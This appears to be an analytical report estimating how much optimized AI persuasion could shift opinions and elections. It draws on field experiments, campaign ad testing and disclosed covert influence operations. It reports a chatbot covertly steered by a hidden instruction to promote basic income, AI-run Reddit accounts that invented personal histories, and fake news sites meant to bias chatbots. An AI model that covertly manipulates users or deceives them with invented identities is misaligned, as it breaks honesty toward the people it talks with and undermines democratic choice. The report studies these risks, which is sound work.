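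The rest is probably because a passing remark is a weak message. In a typical stealth conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. More remarks didn't seem to help. Velez and colleagues used each person's conversations from before the experiment to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening. The third of the stealth group with the most predicted openings received 2.4 times as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but their opinions didn't change any more.

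The two models behind the chatbot could persuade people in a separate paid survey, where they moved opinion on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 SD. Users of the chatbot also changed their opinions about social media when the researchers paid them to discuss it, but the effect faded over the following weeks.

### What the experiment leaves open

Some features of the design probably made stealth persuasion more effective than it would usually be. It is easy to change people's minds about basic income, and participants earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations. Other features may have made it less effective. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasion, and the hidden instruction was deliberately restrained.

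The experiment also provides little evidence about text optimized to change opinions. Velez and colleagues used an automated method to improve the wording of the hidden instruction, but they scored each version on how often and how naturally the chatbot raised basic income, and on whether it did so equally for both sides, rather than on opinion change. They also did not train the models to persuade or use a reward model to choose replies.

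If a reward model had increased the stealth effect by 32%, as it did for the Llama models in Britain, the effect would have risen from 0.034 to 0.045 SD. Judging by this experiment's standard error, about 55,000 people would have to use the chatbot for eight weeks to give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Optimization is therefore much harder to test in the field than in a survey, unless the message is more forceful before optimization.

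A company could make its chatbot argue more forcefully, but users would be more likely to notice. The overt conversation increased people's sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them by 1.55 SD, compared with 0.13 SD for the mild stealth version. Even the stealth instruction made people rate the chatbot as slightly more biased (0.12 SD) and made them slightly less willing to keep using it (0.11 SD), though they sent about as many messages as the control group.

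### Campaign contact in real elections

Real campaigns also provide evidence from outside surveys. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 earlier field experiments with nine new studies of door-to-door canvassing. Its best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on whom Americans vote for in a general election is zero. The next table shows its averages for the earlier experiments, which mostly tested mail, phone calls and canvassing.

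| Type of election and timing | Average effect (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured immediately | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Primary election | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Ballot measure | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

Failure to reach voters can't fully explain why the average effect was about zero. Where possible, Kalla and Broockman used estimates of the effect on people whom the campaign had actually reached. In their own experiments, canvassers spoke face to face with voters in both groups, and only the content of the conversation differed. The experiments that measured opinion in the last two months of the 2016 campaign still found an average effect of about −0.3 pp (standard error 1 pp).

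Kalla and Broockman argue that voters near the end of a general election already know each candidate's party and have heard most of the arguments they care about. Primaries and ballot measures have no party labels, so a new argument has more influence. Voters have also heard less early in a campaign. In August 2016, canvassing in Ohio raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 percentage points, but the effect was gone by the election. The same canvassing had no effect when repeated in the final weeks.

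They found a few exceptions close to Election Day but warn that these could be flukes. In Oregon in 2008, a group that supported abortion rights surveyed voters and sent mail only to those who agreed with it. Many of these voters didn't realize that their Republican senator did not consistently support abortion rights. The mail reduced support for the senator by about 4 percentage points. His position was unusually unpopular in the state, and the group had to pay for a survey to find these voters.

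The estimate of zero applies to candidates, whereas most of the AI experiments measured opinions on policies, which are more like ballot measures. Kalla and Broockman also had little evidence about television and online ads, and each experiment they analyzed measured the effect of one extra contact, not a whole campaign.

Their results also bear on how much a campaign can gain by choosing its best message. Effects in experiments from the last two months of general elections varied no more than chance would explain, so τ may be close to zero. But many of these experiments had margins of error of 5 percentage points or more, so they could easily have missed a τ of 1 point.

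### Do survey winners also change behavior?

A survey can help a campaign that wants signatures, donations or votes only if the messages that change opinions most also change behavior most. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* tests this with 14,779 British adults. A chatbot tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, which required a name and email address.

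Across 15 combinations of models and instructions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was only 0.05 (95% interval about −0.5 to 0.5). In a second experiment with eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18 (about −0.6 to 0.8). Both estimates are imprecise because there were so few conditions. The strategies also had similar effects on signing, from 16 to 24 percentage points, which left little variation to predict.

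The results suggest that optimizing for opinions can select the wrong message for getting people to act. In the first experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.20 SD under instructions to give facts about the issue, compared with 0.07 SD under other instructions. But signing rose by 12 and 13 percentage points, respectively. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

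This is probably a bigger problem for efforts to raise turnout than for efforts to change whom people vote for. Someone who is going to vote anyway can act on a new opinion without any extra effort, while a non-voter has to be persuaded to go and vote. In one case, a survey ranking did carry over to behavior. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI outperformed professional canvassers at raising donations as well as at changing opinions.

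### Which losses could erase the benefit of optimization?

In the earlier example, an ordinary message moves opinion by 4 pp in a survey and an optimized one moves it by 6 pp. If both lose 90% of their effect outside the survey, 0.4 and 0.6 pp remain. The optimized message is still 50% more persuasive, but its lead shrinks from 2 pp to 0.2 pp.

People's choice of topics should reduce effects in this proportional way. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%. Someone who never mentions immigration won't hear a chatbot's argument about it, however good, unless the chatbot changes the subject.

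All effects may also shrink by a similar proportion outside paid surveys because survey participants differ from other people. The overt conversation about basic income moved voters by 0.36 SD, compared with 0.56 to 0.82 SD for participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The two tests differed in other ways, but Chen and colleagues found that Prolific participants seemed more willing to engage with a chatbot than people who came from Meta ads. The best message would differ between the two groups only if they respond to different arguments.

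An optimized message can lose its advantage if fewer people finish reading it. Survey participants are paid to finish a long, fact-filled conversation, but other people can leave. If 10% of people finish the ordinary message in this example and 6% finish the optimized one, the average effects are 0.40 and 0.36 pp, so the optimized message is worse. Velez and colleagues found a hint of this problem. They generated openly persuasive replies to messages that users had sent to the stealth chatbot, and a model trained to predict which replies people like scored the stealth chatbot's replies 0.41 SD higher. The usual optimization loop would miss this problem because it uses data only from paid participants.

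Competing messages may hurt an optimized message more than an ordinary one. Survey participants usually hear only one side, while voters hear both. Kalla and Broockman cite research in which hearing both sides often eliminated the effect of an argument's framing. If a message is persuasive because it contains many facts that people haven't heard, it loses that advantage once the news has covered them. An opponent can also optimize its own messages, and the two sides' gains may then largely cancel out. Such cancellation doesn't explain Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero effect, because an opponent couldn't have known which voters were in the treatment group.

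People's wish to please the researcher could make the benefit of optimization look too small or too large. If a survey measures effects of 4 pp for an unoptimized message and 6 pp for an optimized one, but politeness adds 2 pp to both, the real effects are 2 and 4 pp. The optimized message is then twice as persuasive, not 50% more persuasive. But optimization rewards anything that changes survey answers, including making the researcher's preferred answer more obvious. If the optimized message gained its extra 2 pp that way, its lead would disappear outside the survey. Politeness may also have inflated the gap in the basic income experiment, because people in the overt group answered the questions right after a conversation that was plainly trying to persuade them.

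Experimenters could reduce several of these problems while still using surveys by letting participants stop reading without losing pay, showing them the other side's argument as well, and asking for their opinions later in a survey that seems unrelated. Kalla and Broockman's partner organization used this last method, with questionnaires that covered dozens of topics and did not appear connected to the canvassing. A message that persuaded people most under these conditions would be more likely to do so in ordinary life, but each change would shrink the differences between messages and so require more participants.

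### When people bring politics to the chatbot

The strongest reason to expect larger effects in the future is that people are starting to ask chatbots about politics on their own, without being paid or steered toward the topic. A Pew report found that 49% of American adults have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024 (covered in Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). In a February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 13% of adults use chatbots to get news.

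Fewer people use chatbots for elections. In October 2026, 8% of American adults said they were using them for information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article about the same survey, adds that 40% of these users had asked for suggestions on how to decide their vote. That is about 3% of all adults, or roughly 8 million people. In an April poll for Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% of adults were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help choose a candidate.

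Records of actual conversations also show limited use. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with its Claude model concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics made up about 0.5% of conversations in April and May, and that only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice. But the political share of conversations rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May, so people seem to turn to chatbots more when they have to vote.

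These conversations could be more persuasive than the stealth remarks about basic income. A person who asks how to vote on an obscure ballot measure is paying attention, wants a full answer and may have heard little about it elsewhere. Ballot measures are also where Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact works. Some chatbots already recommend candidates, as McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

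On the other hand, people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably more interested in politics than most, and such people tend to be harder to persuade. Many also hear more than one side, because they use chatbots alongside other sources. In the October survey, 71% of those using chatbots for election information had used them to check something they had heard or read elsewhere.

An experiment could measure how much these conversations matter by randomly varying the answers people get to their own political questions. The chatbot that Velez and colleagues built handled 1,501 conversations about the midterm elections in eight weeks. That might be enough to detect an effect as large as the overt conversation's, but detecting a 1 pp advantage for an optimized answer over an ordinary one would take the 7,000 people calculated earlier.

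## Could optimized messages change an election result?

An optimized message could change the result of a very close election, but probably not one with a margin of a whole percentage point. The extra votes it wins are the product of four numbers:

extra votes = gain per person reached × share of voters reached × retention on Election Day × field discount

The gain is how much more the optimized message changes votes than an ordinary message would. The field discount is the share of a survey effect that remains when people see the message in ordinary life.

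### A worked example

Suppose optimization adds 1 percentage point to a message's effect on votes, the campaign reaches 10% of voters, and 40% of the effect remains on Election Day. Multiplying these gives 0.04 percentage points, or four extra votes in every 10,000, before any discount for weaker effects in the field.

All three numbers are assumptions. The gain of 1 pp is four times what testing 20 ads would have added in the 2020 presidential race, but less than half of what it would have added in the 2018 races. The retention is close to the share of the effect that remained a month after conversations with GPT-4o, and the reach is a guess. Chen and colleagues asked experts about the field discount for video ads, and the median answer was 14%. Applying that figure would reduce the result to 0.0056 pp, or about one vote in 18,000.

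A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so a losing campaign only has to win over slightly more than half the margin. The next table applies the example to four close elections.

| Election | Winning margin (votes) | Switched votes needed | Votes gained before field discount | Votes gained after 14% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa's 2nd congressional district, 2020 | 6 | 4 | 160 | 22 |
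| Florida, president, 2000 | 537 | 269 | 2,400 | 330 |
| Georgia, president, 2020 | 11,779 | 5,890 | 2,000 | 280 |
| Poland, president, 2025 | 370,000 | 185,000 | 8,300 | 1,200 |

The optimized message would have changed the result in Iowa and Florida even after the discount. In Georgia, it would have won a third of the votes needed before the discount and a twentieth after it. Poland's election was close by most standards, with a margin of 1.8 percentage points, but the message would have fallen far short of changing the result.

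### Which number matters most

Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the result, so those with the widest plausible ranges matter most. The next table changes one number at a time and keeps the others, including the 14% field discount, at their values in the example.

| | Low value | High value | Extra votes at low value (pp) | Extra votes at high value (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain per person reached | 0.24 pp | 2.6 pp | 0.0013 | 0.015 |
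| Share of voters reached | 1% | 80% | 0.0006 | 0.045 |
| Retention on Election Day | 14% | 100% | 0.0020 | 0.014 |
| Field discount | 1% | 60% | 0.0004 | 0.024 |

The gains come from the ad-testing examples for 2020 and 2018, and the field discounts are the lowest and highest expert guesses. The low retention figure is the share of the effect of AI conversations that remained after a median of ten months, while 100% retention would require a message on Election Day. The range for reach is a guess.

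Reach varies 80-fold, the field discount 60-fold, and the gain from optimization 11-fold. A campaign with a decent message would therefore usually gain more by reaching more people or getting them to pay attention than by improving the text.

A campaign can't easily raise all four numbers at once. Television reaches most voters but gets little of their attention, while a chatbot gets a lot of attention from the few people who use it. Waiting until the last days before a general election would raise retention, but Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact at that stage had almost no average effect on votes.

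The example also counts only one contact per voter. A television campaign may show people the same ad dozens of times, and the gains from choosing a better ad would add up if the effects of each viewing do.

### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

The best evidence on candidates comes from *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, which Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. They randomly assigned voters to chat with a language model that supported one of two leading candidates, and measured the voters' preferences on a 0–100 scale. The next table gives the effects on people who initially opposed the model's candidate, as Waldron (2026) reports them in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*.

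| Election | Participants | Movement toward the model's candidate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | About 2,300 | 3.9 toward Harris, 1.5 toward Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 |

Waldron puts the 3.9-point shift toward Harris at about four times the effect of ads tested in 2016 and 2020. This comparison overstates the chatbot's advantage because the 3.9 points cover only people who initially opposed her. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations moved support by 2 to 3 points across all American participants.

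About a third of the American effect remained a month later, so 3.9 points would have shrunk to about 1.3. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* quotes Rand's estimate that one in 25 Americans and one in ten Canadians and Poles reported changing how they intended to vote.

The effects may have been smaller in the United States because voters already had firm opinions of Donald Trump, as with the 2020 presidential ads. In a related experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits, consistent with the results of the field experiments on ballot measures.

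Even a 10-point effect requires many conversations to change a national result. If a third of the effect lasted until Election Day in Poland, as in the United States, each conversation with an opposing voter would switch about 0.033 votes on average. Switching 185,000 votes would then take conversations with about 5.5 million people, more than half of the winning candidate's voters, even if the effect were as strong as in the experiment. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the model would try to persuade them, and that the effects might differ in real campaigns.

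These chatbots were told to be respectful and use facts, but they were not trained on measured opinion change. If a reward model had improved them by 6%, as it did for commercial models in Britain, their effect would have risen from 3.9 points to 4.1. With the 32% improvement seen in open-source models, it would have risen to 5.1. The 1 pp gain in the worked example is therefore near the top of what current evidence supports for an American presidential race.

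### Telephone calls from AI

A campaign could also have a language model phone voters. Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University and colleagues tested such calls on about 4,300 American adults in May and June 2025 and published the results in *PNAS* in 2026. The calls were about government spending on national defense or aid to the poor, so the experiment measured opinions on policies, not support for candidates.

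Participants first answered three questions about each kind of spending. The researchers then randomly assigned them a topic and a male- or female-sounding caller, balancing the groups by gender and party (Dolan, *Researchers used AI phone calls*, 2026). In a call of two to three minutes, GPT-4o asked for each participant's position and argued for the opposite one. The researchers used 14 synthetic voices, according to the Russian newspaper Век (*Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками*, 2026).

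On average, opinions moved toward the caller's side, and they moved further on defense than on aid to the poor. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the research group's summary, reports that female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. According to Век, this effect was small and came from an exploratory subgroup analysis, so it needs another test.

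The result suggests that a campaign would gain little from testing male against female voices, because their true effects are nearly the same. Testing different arguments or topics looks more promising. The experiment avoided the main difficulty of real phone campaigns, because participants had agreed to take part and knew they would talk with an AI.

### What testing does to the cost of a vote

Hewitt and colleagues estimated the value of testing by simulating Senate campaigns with media budgets between $500,000 and $5 million. They assumed that untested television ads cost $200 per vote gained. That estimate came from earlier research on real elections, so their figures already account for persuasion that fades and viewers who don't pay attention. They used the Swayable archive only to estimate how much better or worse than average each ad might be.

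For each budget, the researchers tried different numbers of ads and respondents and simulated 10,000 tests of each combination. In each simulation, the campaign spent the rest of its money broadcasting the ad that had scored best. When ads differed as much as they did in the archive, campaigns won the most votes by spending 10% to 13% of their media budget on producing and testing ads. Campaigns did best without testing when ads barely differed.

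Testing lowered the cost per vote for every campaign, but the richest paid about $50 less per vote than the smallest because they could test more ads on more people. Suppose two campaigns each spend 12% of their budget on testing. The one with $5 million finds an ad 60% more persuasive than average, while the one with $500,000 finds an ad only 20% more persuasive.

| Media budget | Votes without testing | Votes with testing | Cost per vote with testing |
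|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 25,000 | 35,200 | $142 |
| $500,000 | 2,500 | 2,640 | $189 |

The 60% and 20% are assumptions, but they produce a gap close to the simulated one. The larger campaign gains 10,200 votes from testing, which could decide a close Senate race if the opposing campaign did not respond.

Hewitt and colleagues assume in their simulations that an ad 50% better than average in a survey is also 50% better than average on television. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this for election results. If people pay so little attention to television ads that good and bad ones work about equally well, money spent on testing would be wasted.

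### Are chatbots cheaper than ads?

Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign ads. In their first experiment, with 5,198 people, conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a video of a teacher each raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points immediately and 5 points about a month later. A second experiment with 5,267 people found that a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than real campaign ads on three policies.

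The researchers then estimated what it would cost to reach people outside the experiment. They divided the cost of each contact by its assumed lasting effect.

| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect (pp) | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-skippable YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an unpaid invitation on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
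| Chatbot, through the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot comes out cheaper because Chen and colleagues applied very different field discounts. They assumed that ads keep 1% of their survey effect, the lowest guess from any of their experts, while chatbots keep all of it. They chose the low figure for ads because real campaigns often have very small effects and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. They acknowledge that the figure for chatbots may be too high.

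If ads keep 14% of their effect, the experts' median estimate, they would cost about $7 per person persuaded. Chatbots would cost between $340 and $530 if they also kept 14%. That is probably too pessimistic, because someone who chooses to talk with a chatbot is more attentive than someone waiting for an ad to end. But even if chatbots kept their full effect, ads would be cheaper once they kept slightly more than 2% of theirs.

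Newer chatbots may compare better with video. In the August 2025 experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, they won over about 20 people in 100, compared with 14 for a video. If their lasting effect were larger than the video's by the same proportion, the cheapest chatbot would cost about $34 per person persuaded instead of $48.

Best-of-k selection could make a chatbot more persuasive without lowering the cost per person persuaded. Chen and colleagues paid about $0.05 per conversation to run their model. If each draft cost as much as the original reply, using 20 drafts would add $0.95, raising the cost of a Prolific conversation by 40%. If persuasion rose by only 6%, the cost per person persuaded would increase. With 12 drafts and a 32% gain, it would fall slightly, from $48 to about $45. Cheaper models would make the extra drafts more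 worthwhile.

A chatbot campaign would also soon run out of people willing to talk. Prolific had around 110,000 active American users, of whom a chatbot could persuade about 5,500. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the paid Meta ad to 130 million adults would lead to 1.1 million conversations of at least two user messages and persuade about 57,000 people. Those people would be 0.04% of the audience, and they would be spread across the country instead of concentrated where the election is close. They would have changed their minds about a policy, which might not change which candidate they vote for.

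### More power for rich campaigns, or a draw?

Hewitt and colleagues argue that testing increases the influence of money. A test costs the same however many times a campaign airs the winning ad, so campaigns with larger advertising budgets gain more from testing.

AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* argues instead that cheap chatbots could help poorer campaigns by letting them have personal conversations with voters without a large staff. Campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online political advertising in the 2024 election cycle, so a cheaper alternative would be valuable. But in the unpaid Meta test by Chen and colleagues, finding each person to talk with cost $3.63 and running the model cost $0.05, so a free model would have saved just over 1%. Chatbots would help a poor campaign more if it already had volunteers' contacts or a list of voters willing to reply.

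Optimization cancels out when both campaigns use it, if they have equal budgets and gain equally from testing. In the earlier example, two campaigns with $5 million each would both go from 25,000 to 35,200 votes, leaving the margin unchanged.

When one campaign is richer than the other, optimization can increase its advantage even if both campaigns' ads improve by the same percentage. If advertising wins 25,000 votes for the richer campaign and 10,000 for the other, the richer one gains a net 15,000 votes. Making both campaigns' ads 30% more effective raises that to 19,500. The two views therefore mostly describe different races, though both calculations assume that each side's ads work independently. If voters who hear two strong arguments keep their original opinion, the richer campaign's extra gain would be smaller.

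### What campaigns did in 2025 and 2026

Testing ads in randomized surveys is already common in American campaigns. Swayable tested ads for Democrats in 20% of the closest House races in 2018 and 56% in 2022, as well as in every Senate race rated a toss-up in 2020 and 2022. There is much less evidence that campaigns have trained language models on the results.

Campaigns used AI widely in the 2026 midterms, mainly to produce content. In early October, Franz and Ridout reported $80 million of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads (*We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, 2026). Two weeks later, Rogelberg reported $137 million, up from almost nothing in the previous election cycle (*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). More than 70% of the AI campaign videos had no disclosure. The *Washington Post* found that 39 congressional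 candidates reported paying for OpenAI subscriptions (cited in Slashdot, *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters*, 2026).

AI can make an ad cheaper to produce without making it more persuasive. How much campaigns spend on AI-made ads also doesn't show how many of those ads they tested. Cheaper production could still help with testing, because a campaign could afford to make a more varied set of ads to test.

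Some campaigns also used AI to hold text conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic House candidate in West Virginia who was "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters. Such chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, using material approved by the campaign. They record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a company's own case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election.

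Voters may dislike AI-mediated outreach even when its arguments are good. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an experiment on this with 1,800 people in the United States and Britain. It distinguishes a penalty for trying to persuade people from a penalty for using AI to do it. A campaign that measures only whether its messages change opinions on an issue would miss any damage to its own reputation.

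No independent study has measured how many votes optimized AI messages won in any election in 2025 or 2026. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that after heavy Republican losses in the midterms, the party's strategists said campaigns were still learning to use AI. The election results can't show that the ads didn't sway voters, as the title claims. James Talarico won the Texas Senate race despite being one of the candidates most often targeted with deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio), but he might have won by more without them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects found in studies have not carried over to the real world because AI can't make people listen.

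A small effect would be very hard to detect. In the worked example, people who get the optimized message are 0.4 pp more likely to vote for the candidate on Election Day than people who get the ordinary one, before the field discount. Votes are secret, so researchers would have to ask people how they voted. If the answers still had a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for earlier preferences, researchers would need about 79,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the field discount reduced the difference to 14% of its original size, they would need about 4 million, roughly four-fifths as many people as voted in Georgia in 2020.

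## What would a covert influence operation gain?

A covert influence operation tries to change opinion while hiding who is behind it. It would usually gain less from optimized text than an open campaign, because the operations that technology companies have exposed had plenty of text but very few readers. The main exception is an actor who controls an assistant that millions of people already use.

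### How a covert operation differs from a campaign

A covert operator would need the same 7,000-person test as a campaign to detect a difference of 1 percentage point between two messages. The operator could probably afford the test, which would cost about $14,000. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes Russian plans for covert interference in Africa with annual budgets of up to $600,000. Finding the right respondents would be harder. Paid survey panels cover the United States and Britain well, but probably include far fewer people in Burundi or Madagascar, two countries the same planner asked about. The company running the survey would also have records that could expose the operator.

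A covert operation may have little time for testing. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement began planning a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who is now prime minister, and the campaign was running by the end of the month. Two weeks is enough for one survey but hardly for repeated rounds of testing and training.

A campaign can also air its winning ad for months, while a covert operator may lose its accounts within days. By the Chinese user's own count, platforms removed almost 200 accounts in the first few days of the operation against Takaichi.

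A covert influence operation's scarcest resource is attention. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt. Six accounts on X published one each. The most successful post came from an account with more than 600,000 followers and got over 150,000 views. The least successful came from an account with 827 followers and got 57 views. OpenAI concludes that audience size probably mattered more than the text.

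If optimizing these posts won one extra vote per 100 readers in a survey, then after applying the 40% retention and 14% field discount from the election example, it would gain 84 votes from the post with 150,000 views and none from the other. That estimate is generous, because many people scroll past a post without reading it or can't vote in the country concerned. Using the larger account multiplied views by more than 2,600, whereas the reward model in the British experiments made open-source models about a third more persuasive.

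### Why engagement is a poor substitute for measured opinion

An operator that can't survey its audience can still count views, likes, shares and comments. But the most-viewed Rybar post got its views mostly because its account had the most followers, so an operator would learn little by copying its style.

Operators also create much of the engagement themselves. In an operation defending an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina, ChatGPT users generated articles and then comments on them, and a range of accounts posted the comments underneath. Genuine reactions can be misleading too. Michigan Public (2024) reports that some of the little real engagement with the first group of operations OpenAI exposed came from people calling the posts fake. People who share a political post often already agreed with it.

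Staff targets may further reduce what an operation gains from optimizing its text. The instructions for the Argentine operation required each fake account to post 20 times a day and asked for daily progress updates. Someone judged by those numbers has a reason to write more posts, but not to make them more persuasive.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the closest thing to an optimization loop in these cases. A team, probably at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments, used ChatGPT to edit its work reports. One report covered a Facebook campaign that combined ordinary posts with paid ads and "iterative testing of topics, formats and audiences". The stated aims were to reach new audiences and keep accounts alive. OpenAI describes no attempt to measure opinions, and most of the posts it found got little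 or no engagement.

### What exposed operations achieved

OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. In Category 1, content is on one platform and doesn't spread. In Category 3, it has appeared in several communities on several platforms, and in Category 4, it has reached mainstream media. The next table covers the operations OpenAI rated in its February and June reports and in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

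| Operation | Likely origin | Observed reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Several countries, including Pakistan | Single-digit reactions to typical Facebook posts; some articles in regional news outlets | Low 4 |
| Articles on African politics | Russia | One Facebook page with 3,000 followers; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| Posts for the Rybar network and other accounts | Russia | From 57 to over 150,000 views for posts from one prompt | High 3 |
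| Posts about American data centers and tariffs | China | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| Promotion of a supposed think tank in Israel | Russia | Few views; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |

The two highest ratings reflect articles that news sites published, not large audiences on social media. Many of the African articles carried the name of Dr. Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists, and his photograph matched that of a law student in St. Petersburg. Fluent text may help get such an article past an editor, but the scale measures how far content spreads, not whether it changes readers' minds.

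These cases are also a biased sample, because they include only operators who used ChatGPT and got caught. The Chinese user's status reports give a rarer view from inside an operation. In them, one unit counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. According to the reports, harassment was more successful, and some dissidents lost followers, posted less or gave up. OpenAI could not confirm all of this. Text optimized for persuasion would add little to intimidation, which doesn't depend on changing anyone's opinion.

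The best evidence on how AI writing changes an influence operation comes from DCWeekly, a propaganda site with ties to Russia. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared the site's articles from before and after it adopted AI. With AI, the site published at more than twice the rate of its busiest earlier period and covered a wider range of topics. In a survey of 880 American adults, the later articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones, although a sample of that size could miss a difference of a few points.

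The site therefore published more articles without becoming less persuasive. Doubling the number of articles is worth more than a 32% improvement in the text if it also doubles the number of people reached, but the gain is much smaller if the same readers see more articles.

An earlier experiment suggests that propagandists can benefit from selecting the better articles even without opinion data. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3, a model from 2020, could write highly persuasive propaganda articles. The articles became more persuasive when a fluent English speaker edited the instructions or discarded the weaker articles. Any operator can do this, so optimized text should be compared with text that someone has already checked.

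### Reaching people through chatbots

Some propaganda now reaches people through chatbots as well as social media. On October 20, 2026, a fake video accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. It drew more than 850,000 views in a day before X suspended the account. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview, as well as Microsoft's Copilot, repeated the false claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The article argues that chatbots gave the claim more authority and a much wider audience than a social media post could. But it gives no figure for how many people asked a chatbot about Talarico, and it notes that Storm-1516 may not have targeted chatbots deliberately.

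CyberScoop's *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (2026) describes a network of fake local news sites in 14 states that researchers believe is meant to make chatbots favor certain candidates. These pages are aimed first at software that collects web text, so data on what persuades human readers would have limited use in writing them.

### Is the persuasion missing or just hard to see?

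Tadepalli argues that if AI is as persuasive as experiments suggest, its effects should be visible by now in elections and online. He points out that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, 1.7% replied, and only 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or two to three of every thousand voters texted. He also doubts that the hundreds of fake accounts that opposed limits on chip exports to China changed anyone's mind.

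His explanation is that experiments make persuasion easy. Participants volunteer their attention, and the AI can write them long messages that they trust by default, while an anonymous social media account lacks these advantages.

The argument about the polls can rule out only very large effects. In the worked example on elections, an optimized message gained at most 0.04 percentage points nationally, a hundredth of the polling error. The AI ads may have had no effect, or they may have won thousands of votes without anyone being able to detect the effect.

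For foreign operations, Tadepalli relies on OpenAI's first report, from 2024, in which none of the five operations rated above Category 2. Several later operations rated higher, as the table shows, but the details mostly support him because operators got more articles published without attracting many more readers.

But a successful covert operation might never appear in such a report. In the Reddit experiment, AI-run accounts posted for months, and the forum's moderators learned of it only when the researchers told them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, notes that these accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing people's minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote for the same forum, the model ranked around the 78th percentile. The live accounts could invent personal histories, but the two rankings were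 measured differently, so the gap isn't a reliable estimate of how much lying adds. The forum's users also ask for replies, so the accounts didn't have to win their attention.

Secrecy makes the failure to find successful operations weaker evidence that there are none, but it isn't evidence that they exist. An operation large enough to move a national electorate would need to reach millions of people, which is difficult to hide.

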